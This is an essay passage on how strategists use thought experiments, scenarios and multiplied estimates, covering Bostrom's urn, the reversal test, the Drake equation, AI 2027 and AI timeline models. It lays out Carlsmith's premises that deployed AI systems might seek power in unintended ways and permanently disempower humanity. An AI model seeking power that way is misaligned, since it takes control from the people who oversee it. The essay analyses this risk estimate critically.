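Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that people have made 1,000 potentially dangerous inventions without disaster, and that each had the same independent chance of being a black ball. At the 95% confidence level, this record rules out a chance above about 3 in 1,000. But if the chance were 3 in 1,000, the next 1,000 inventions would include a black ball with a probability of about 95%. Survivors would also see a clean record however high the risk had been. Engler and Fischer (2024) set out to quantify the risk in *Drawing blanks and winning*, but any such estimate depends on assumptions about inventions that nobody has made.

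Readers also disagree about how far the urn supports policy conclusions. Bostrom writes that a general ability to handle black balls of the easy-nukes kind would require real-time worldwide surveillance. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes that the urn contains such balls but still finds this recommendation unhelpful. A commenter thought the essay was not really disagreeing with Bostrom, and its author replied that Bostrom advocates the policy rather than just analysing it. Bostrom's paper supports both readings, since it says that its considerations need further analysis before they could lead to definite policy conclusions.

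Some philosophers think Norton leaves something out. They often cite Galileo's argument against the idea that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one would hold it back, and the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it would also fall faster. James Robert Brown held that cases like this give direct insight into the laws of nature. Norton replied that people can invent thought experiments for opposite conclusions, so we would still need a way to tell good ones from bad. Tamar Gendler claimed, more modestly, that an Aristotelian could in principle escape the contradiction, for example by denying that the tied stones have any definite speed as a single body, and that imagining the stones is what makes this escape look absurd.

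Kuhn's 1964 essay on thought experiments describes a use that particularly suits disentanglement. An unusual case can reveal that a concept people use every day contains a contradiction they hadn't noticed because ordinary cases never exposed it. Kuhn's account is compatible with Norton's view, and strategists lose nothing by also writing out the argument.

In 1980 Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that works by provoking a gut reaction. He was criticizing John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. The scenario is supposed to show that a computer running a program understands nothing. Dennett thought that readers picture a fairly simple set of rules, when a program that could hold such a conversation would be enormously complex. But he also used intuition pumps freely, and recommended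 Douglas Hofstadter's advice to "turn all the knobs", which means changing each detail of the story to see whether the reaction stays the same.

The urn metaphor can be changed in several ways. Inventors might glimpse a ball's colour before pulling it out, as Szilard did when he saw what a chain reaction could lead to. A white ball might turn a black one grey, as a vaccine could do for an engineered germ. People might also be able to choose which part of the urn to reach into. With these changes, the metaphor supports steering research more than it supports watching everybody. Bostrom's definitions allow for some of this, since a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable. The changes are therefore compatible with his hypothesis, but they remove the impression that disaster is only a matter of time.

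### The reversal test

A thought experiment can also test the judgement of the person considering it. Bostrom and Ord (2006) designed one in *The Reversal Test* to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers received. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable option.

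The paper's main example is a safe, affordable technology for raising human intelligence. Many people expect its overall consequences to be bad because, for example, it might increase inequality or help people invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most would say no, so they must believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Very few of the many possible levels of intelligence can be better than those on either side, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were. Unless the critics can explain why it is, there is reason to suspect bias.

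Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. Bostrom and Ord think this argument fails for intelligence, partly because the extra food a large brain needs used to be scarce and is now easy to get. The difficulty of making a change can also outweigh its benefits. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. Uncertainty can also be a reason to leave things alone, but only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

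Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal" to deal with the difficulties of adjusting to a change. In this scenario, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to offset it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will gradually become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. But letting the poison disappear has the same result as enhancing intelligence in the first place, and people would face the same difficulties in adjusting.

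The test shows that certain combinations of opinions need defending. It does not prove that enhancement would be good, and it considers only consequences, so someone who objects to genetic engineering on principle can ignore it. Bostrom and Ord also note that it is less conclusive for very large changes. It is also less useful for the many quantities that people have already adjusted to suit themselves. Someone who opposes turning an office thermostat either up or down probably isn't biased, because the staff have been adjusting it for years.

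The test works better on open AI research. Anyone who thinks that laboratories should stay exactly as open as they are now should be able to say why. Companies presumably chose their current level of openness largely for commercial reasons, so it would be surprising if it were also the safest.

### Order and framing

The poisoned water supply is also an intuition pump, and experiments have found that people's reactions to such stories depend on the wording. Bostrom and Ord describe the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read that a disease would probably kill 600 people and chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. 72% chose the certain outcome when told that 200 people would be saved, but 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome.

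The order in which people read scenarios also affects their judgments. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) asked people about a man who always judges the temperature correctly because a falling rock "rewired" his brain without his knowledge. People were more willing to say that he knows the temperature after reading about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing after reading about someone who clearly had it. Philosophical training does not seem to reduce order effects much. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers as well as other people, and in 2015 that the effect persisted among specialists and among philosophers whom they had encouraged to reflect.

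Defenders of thought experiments have several replies. Jennifer Wright (2010) found that the order of cases affected people's verdicts on unclear cases but not on clear ones, and that people were less confident about the verdicts that shifted. If so, we can give less weight to hesitant reactions. Timothy Williamson argues that people judge imaginary cases with the same ability they use for everyday questions, such as what would have happened if they had left home earlier, so a general distrust of thought experiments would also cast doubt on much ordinary reasoning. Herman Cappelen argues that philosophers mostly defend their verdicts with reasons and do not treat gut reactions as evidence.

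These replies are more convincing for familiar situations than for strategy, where cases are often unclear and far from everyday experience. A reader who thought about worldwide surveillance before reading about the glass-and-battery bomb might weigh the two differently. Presenting a case in more than one order and wording is therefore worthwhile, and the reversal test is a systematic way to vary the wording.

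### Exploratory engineering

Some invented cases rely much less on intuition because physics constrains them. Nielsen (2023) opens notes on the vulnerable world hypothesis with a passage by Carl Sagan about why we see no aliens. One suggestion is that all advanced civilisations destroy themselves, a despairing conclusion that Sagan considered premature. The harder it is to cross space, the less explanation we need for not seeing aliens.

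In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) use exploratory engineering, which means working out what future engineers could plausibly build within known physics. They calculate that a civilisation could launch probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

- **The payload.** Each probe carries a machine that can build copies of itself from local materials. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a mass of 30 grams, with 500 tonnes as an upper limit. They point out that an acorn of about one gram already assembles a large structure.
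- **The probe.** The machine has to slow down when it arrives. At 80% of the speed of light, a fusion rocket for this purpose brings the launch mass to 15 tonnes.
- **The power supply.** Machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. They begin with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each new batch of mirrors powers further mining. If each batch takes five years to process and place, the whole job takes 31 years, and most of the planet's mass goes in the last four.
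- **The launch.** At this speed the probes can reach 762 million galaxies. Two probes for each makes 1.52 billion, and accelerating them takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The launchers waste half of their energy, so they need twice as much. The swarm delivers a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which supplies that amount in 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

Faster probes, at 99% of the speed of light, could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. The same method can estimate how many galaxies could have sent probes to us. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies, so the absence of visitors is more puzzling than if they could only have come from our own galaxy.

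The calculation shows that energy would not be the obstacle, by an enormous margin. Even with a 500-tonne payload, the launch would take 11,400 years, which is very short by cosmic standards. But the calculation only suggests that anyone could build the machines. Armstrong and Sandberg say it is much easier to show that something is compatible with physics than that people could plausibly achieve it. To get from the first to the second, they assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including self-replication, and that they can automate any task they can perform. The paper discusses why a civilisation might want to colonise the universe, but the calculation does not show whether any would.

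The plan needs many designs to work together. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge this but argue that most steps have alternatives. For example, a probe that could not be made thin enough to avoid collisions might carry a shield. This is a good defence of a claim about what is possible, because one workable route is enough, but it does not support a prediction that events will follow a particular route.

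### How detail misleads

Adding detail to a story can never make it more probable, because every world in which A and B both happen is also one in which A happens. People often judge otherwise, an error that Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. About 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

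In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also tested professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

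Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics argue that these results partly reflect how people understand the word "probable", and that people reason better about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had already found some evidence for the claim about frequencies. The error rate on one problem fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description instead of what percentage did. So the fallacy is not inevitable, but a scenario describes only one possible future, which does not prompt readers to think in frequencies.

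Stories can also make events come too soon. In a scenario with four steps, each step might have a 50% chance of taking six months, a 30% chance of taking a year and a 20% chance of taking two years. A writer who always picks the most likely length gets a two-year story. But the chance that every step takes only six months is one in sixteen, and the average total is almost four years.

### AI 2027

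*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about AI from mid-2025 onwards. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up AI research, and during 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a similar but much shorter scenario in 2021. He joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, thought a reader who missed the date on the 2021 post could take it for a somewhat garbled history of the following four years (*Introducing AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten).

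The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. In the first ending they finished, a race leads to disaster. They then wrote a more hopeful branch, in which developers slow down, from roughly the same starting point.

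Writing out events in order forces authors to answer questions that a general warning does not raise. In the 2026 section of "AI 2027", Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so they have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. A laboratory deciding when to spend money on security needs to consider this choice, which a general warning that spies might steal AI models leaves out.

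Readers can also find gaps that the authors missed. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that in the race ending the leading AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though the same story includes spectacular progress in medicine. A vaguer forecast would have been harder to criticise, whereas this objection is specific enough for the authors to answer or accept.

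*AI 2027*'s authors expected their story to be wrong in places. They offered prizes for alternative scenarios and warned that the transition in 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower. They also said that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median dates were somewhat later. These caveats answer the charge that the authors committed the conjunction fallacy, but readers may still commit it. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* recommended the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convince readers of its authors' "millenarian" ideas. The scenario's two endings offer some variety, but they share a beginning, so reading both does not show readers a future in which that beginning is wrong.

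The scenario makes claims that people can check, unlike the urn. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged in February that the quantities it had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting every quantitative prediction equally gave an average of 75%, but nearly half of them were about computing power.

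- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had AI rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation grew more slowly than predicted.
- AI was speeding up AI research less than expected, mainly because the team had overestimated the effect at the start of 2025.
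- The leading American companies were within about two months of each other. The scenario had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

The last error may matter most for policy, since a company that is only weeks ahead has less room to slow down. A single figure for pace does not show this error. Saying that the world is moving at 65% of the scenario's speed assumes that the events are right and only the dates are wrong. That is a reasonable first approximation for revenue or benchmark scores, but changing the speed would not turn a close race into one with a clear leader.

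Because the team graded its own work, outside opinions are valuable. *AI 2027 Tracker: One Year of Predictions vs Reality* describes an independent site that lists the evidence for and against each prediction and what would change its rating. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had studied the project's models before publication and expected slower progress, found the scenario far-fetched at the time. A year later, it wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. It also noted that several of the authors moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026.

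By November the scenario's most important prediction was ahead of schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI is already accelerating AI progress as much as the scenario predicted it would five months later. The researchers had not expected this either. All of them now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that it will at least match top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of that year.

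Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings but not this use of them. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often agree that AI research will be automated soon, but think the next stage will be slow because AI needs data from other fields that is hard to collect. METR's findings don't test that claim. Tadepalli also thinks the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments as well as from AI assistance. In the scenario, automated research leads to general superintelligence within months. The events of 2025 and 2026 can test the chapters before that transition, but not yet the transition itself.

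## How do back-of-envelope models work, and when do they mislead?

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a numerical model. Such models can run to hundreds of lines of code, but most develop from a method simple enough to do on the back of an envelope. The modeller splits an unknown quantity into factors, estimates each one and combines them, usually by multiplying. People call this Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to set such problems.

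The best-known back-of-envelope problem is to estimate how many piano tuners work in a large city. A city of three million people, with 2.5 people per household, has 1.2 million households. If one household in twenty owns a piano and has it tuned once a year, the city needs 60,000 tunings a year. A tuner who tunes four pianos a day, 250 days a year, does 1,000 tunings, so there is work for about 60 tuners. The true number is probably not exactly 60, but 6 and 600 now look unlikely, and anyone who disagrees can point to the assumption they would change.

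Multiplying several rough estimates can produce a respectable answer because independent errors partly cancel. It helps to think of these errors as factors instead of amounts. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and independent errors on a log scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose four estimates could each be off by a factor of two in either direction. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 16. But some are probably too high and others too low, so the typical error is √4 = 2 doublings, or a factor of four.

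This works less well when one estimate is much more uncertain than the others. If one estimate could be out by a factor of ten and the other three by a factor of two, the combined error is a factor of about 13. Knowing the other three exactly would only reduce it to 10, but narrowing the worst one to a factor of two would reduce it to four. A modeller with extra time should therefore work on the most uncertain estimate. The rule also assumes that the errors are independent. If enthusiasm led a modeller to overestimate all four by these amounts, the result would be too high by a factor of 80.

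### Nine uncertain factors and an empty galaxy

Best guesses for the factors usually give a reasonable average for the product, but they can give a very wrong answer to other questions about it. The Fermi paradox is an example. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life at each one implies many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. People usually make the estimate with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to get the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

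- the rate at which stars form;
- the fraction of stars with planets;
- the number of habitable planets for each of those stars;
- the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears;
- the fraction of those on which intelligence develops;
- the fraction of intelligent civilisations that others could detect;
- the number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) attribute the paradox to the habit of entering a single number for each factor. In their invented example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The natural single estimate is 0.1 for each, which makes the chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it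 has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

We can now draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the nine, and repeat many times. The galaxy is empty in 21.45% of the draws. The average number of civilisations is still 100, pulled up by a minority of draws in which most factors are high. In a typical draw the expected number is only about nine, and in roughly a quarter of draws it is below one. The log-scale rule predicts this wide spread, since one factor typically varies by a multiple of about 2.7 and nine multiplied together vary by a multiple of about 20.

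The large number of stars does not average out this uncertainty, because the uncertainty is about facts that hold for all of them, such as how likely life is to start.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues represented the uncertainty in two ways. They collected dozens of published calculations, whose answers ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations, and randomly recombined the estimates of individual factors. They also chose their own range for each factor based on the science behind it.

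| | Recombined published estimates | Ranges chosen by Sandberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of civilisations in the galaxy | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

The average in the last column is 27 million civilisations, but quoting it alone would be misleading, because the same calculation makes it slightly more likely than not that the galaxy is empty.

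The rate at which life appears on a habitable planet dominates the result. Even with every other factor set to its most optimistic published value, the chance of an empty galaxy is 41%. Sandberg and colleagues gave this rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The reaction that starts life might need a thin film of chemicals under special conditions or might work throughout an ocean, and that difference alone could change the rate by 20 orders of magnitude. If the reaction depends on a long molecule forming by chance, the rate falls exponentially with the molecule's length, so even modest uncertainty about the length makes the rate enormously uncertain.

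All of these figures are estimates made before considering that we have found no other civilisations. Taking that into account raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what one counts as evidence. Detecting no signals from a thousand nearby stars hardly changes it, but the absence of any settlers raises it a great deal, because a civilisation could have crossed the galaxy long ago. The factor that was most uncertain to begin with changes most. The median for the appearance of life drops by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation at most halves. Our failure to find anyone is therefore only weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. This conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the origin of life and intelligence to less than seven orders of magnitude.

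The wide range for the origin of life is a judgement, and a chemist who expects life to start easily could reject it. Recombining the published estimates avoids that judgement but can count the same obstacle twice, because authors disagree about whether a requirement for life belongs under "habitable planets" or "planets on which life appears". A random combination can take a low figure for habitable planets from one author and a low figure for life from another, which would make the chance of an empty galaxy too high. The argument works as long as that chance is substantial, however, and it is substantial in the invented case even with much narrower ranges.

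### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The factors in the Drake equation are mostly rates and fractions. Strategists often multiply probabilities instead. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
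|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand strategy and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
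| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't require every premise to be true. The two premises at 40% lower the result most, accounting for over 60% of the fall from certainty to 5% on a log scale. Raising both to 80% would bring the total to about 21%. The forecast of AI progress matters less. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 94% chance that AGI would exist by 2050. AGI is not quite Carlsmith's milestone, but replacing his 65% forecast with 94% raises the total only to about 7%.

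When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%, without new figures for the premises. Reviewers and superforecasters who worked through the same argument reached very different overall estimates.

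Carlsmith also had two general doubts. One was that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. The other was that the people Carlsmith talked to most about the risk were mostly already worried about it. The 5% includes a rough allowance for both doubts, but readers can't tell how large that allowance is.

### Do long chains produce low answers?

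Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that this way of estimating tends to make things look too unlikely, and named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In the original example, from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee, gave each a chance of about 50%, and multiplied these to get roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

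Three mistakes can produce such an answer. The first is failing to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver judged the later stages using a picture of Trump formed before the race. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than that picture suggested. The second is a reluctance to give any stage a probability near 100%. The third is treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

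Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can give a total that is far too low if the forecaster is reluctant to use high probabilities. If each of six stages has a 95% chance, the total is about 74%. A forecaster who writes 80% for each gets 26%, and one who divides the same story into twelve stages at 80% gets 7%. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, this makes it possible to drive the apparent probability of anything towards zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Studies of overconfidence make this worse by teaching readers to distrust estimates as high as 90%. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Without a market to support them, those two estimates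 might have sounded rash.

Carlsmith acknowledged all three problems. Since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, the 5% is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. To check whether the number of stages affected the estimate, Carlsmith restated the argument in an appendix with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is only weakly reassuring, because Carlsmith was already used to the six-premise version and tried to keep the figures consistent. A better check would be to have someone who had never seen the six premises estimate the three.

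The rule for multiplying probabilities is correct, and the fallacy lies in the figures people put into it. A single direct guess does not avoid the problem, because it can conceal how many things have to go wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same reasoning to the opposite error, which occurs in lists of alternative routes to an outcome. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%, and an author who wants a higher figure can add more routes. It is sensible to estimate the same risk both ways, because if a chain of requirements gives 5% and a list of routes gives 50%, at least one set of inputs is wrong.

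### When the argument itself may be wrong

Widening the ranges of the factors does not help if the calculation has the wrong factors, or contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this for very small risks. Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is:

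P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The term for a sound argument contributes about one in a billion, and the term for an unsound argument contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

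Most arguments probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, despite having strong reasons to be careful. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

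Ord and colleagues suggest estimating P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, in three parts: whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculation is right. For an asteroid's path, these would be the law of gravity, the choice of which bodies to include, and the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, when one program produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

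The correction matters only for very small probabilities. For a risk of 10%, a similar allowance for error might change the answer to 10.001%. The correction raises a tiny estimate because almost any other value would be higher. For an argument that something is virtually certain, it would lower the estimate.

In an extreme case from particle physics, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at the Future of Humanity Institute, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low. If this one had a one in a million chance of being wrong, and disaster would then have a one in a billion chance, the total would be about 10⁻¹⁵. This is still very small,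 but it is at least 10²⁵ times Mangano's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues assumed one in a thousand. Someone who thinks the disaster would be just as unlikely if the argument failed can enter one in a billion and get one in a billion as the result. The formula doesn't show which estimate is right, but using it makes us consider what we would believe about colliders if nobody had done the calculation. Adding a second, independent argument helps more than refining the first, because both would then have to fail.

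### Forecasting AI from 2020 to 2026

Models that estimate when AI will reach some level of ability allow a better test, because their inputs are public and several years have passed.

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors split the question of when transformative AI will arrive into two parts, how much computation it would take to train and when somebody would be able to afford that much. "Transformative" means having at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, including the computing power of a human brain and all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The date when somebody could afford the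 computation depended on spending, the price of computing, and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with less computation. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the result as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds that the anchors hardly mattered, although they looked strange and drew most of the criticism. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one would have barely changed the forecast. The forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating growth in computation, adjusted for better algorithms. Cotra's inputs implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, and the actual figure was about 10.7. Spending on data centres came close to the forecast. Most of the gap came from algorithms, whose efficiency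 improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%.

The growth rate matters much more than the anchors, as a simplified calculation shows. If a transformative AI needs 10¹² times as much effective computation as the best system of 2020, reaching that level takes about 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. If the target is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster. The growth rate was therefore the input most worth researching. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least thought. Her estimate of it relied mainly on one study of image recognition, a fairly easy task on which researchers had already made many of the available improvements.

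Cotra provided tools for changing the inputs, but the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect. This is probably because, as Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had pointed out, it treated important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed numbers. The single-number version of the Drake equation makes the same mistake. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. The model's structure has therefore held up much better than its headline forecast.

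**The AI 2027 model.** By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from METR's estimates of AI systems' "time horizons". A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. One of the two methods behind *AI 2027* started from a horizon of 15 minutes and estimated when it would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a coder's job far faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to ordinary exponential growth and about the same to a faster curve, on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

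In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the models' code and mainly criticized the faster curve. Its doubling times form a geometric series, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 and so on, which adds up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting length or the length a superhuman coder needs.

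If the coder needs a horizon about 1,000 times the starting one, or ten doublings, the curve gets there in 29 months. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 billion times shorter, the curve would reach the same target in under 45 months, so an absurdly incapable AI would get there only about 15 months later. A Reddit user who tried this starting point in the full simulation found that the most likely date was still 2026. The 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the forecasters had given it no range of uncertainty and little justification.

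The forecasters did have an argument for some kind of faster-than-exponential growth. If AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point become infinite. Titotal replied that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, so a general argument for such growth does not support this particular curve. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* expresses gratitude for the substance of the critique but objects that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That objection is fair for a trend with few observations, but it does not explain why the starting ability should matter so little. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique before publication, accepted some of it and changed the model.

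**The AI Futures Model.** In December 2025 the team behind *AI 2027* replaced that model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows AI through three stages: automating coding, automating "research taste" (the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments), and improving itself once it no longer needs human researchers. With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The team broke down the five years:

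- about two years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated, because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and also contained a bug;
- about one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year came from including the computing power that experiments need;
- about one year came from new estimates of other inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons.

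Corrections to the model changed the forecast more than new evidence did. Lifland also adjusted the result by hand. The model forecast a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", for late 2030, and Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. This adjustment is an informal version of the correction for unsound arguments. Lifland had also moved the earlier model's forecast from 2028 to 2030, and felt by December that this had been wise.

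The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

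In August the AI Futures Project admitted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, since nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite one would be enough. It added two other starting points: company revenue, and coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI. For a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.2, it would arrive a year later. That is a serious possibility, because earlier METR experiments had found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low.

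All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. The methods also shared most of a model, so a mistake in the shared part would affect all of them.

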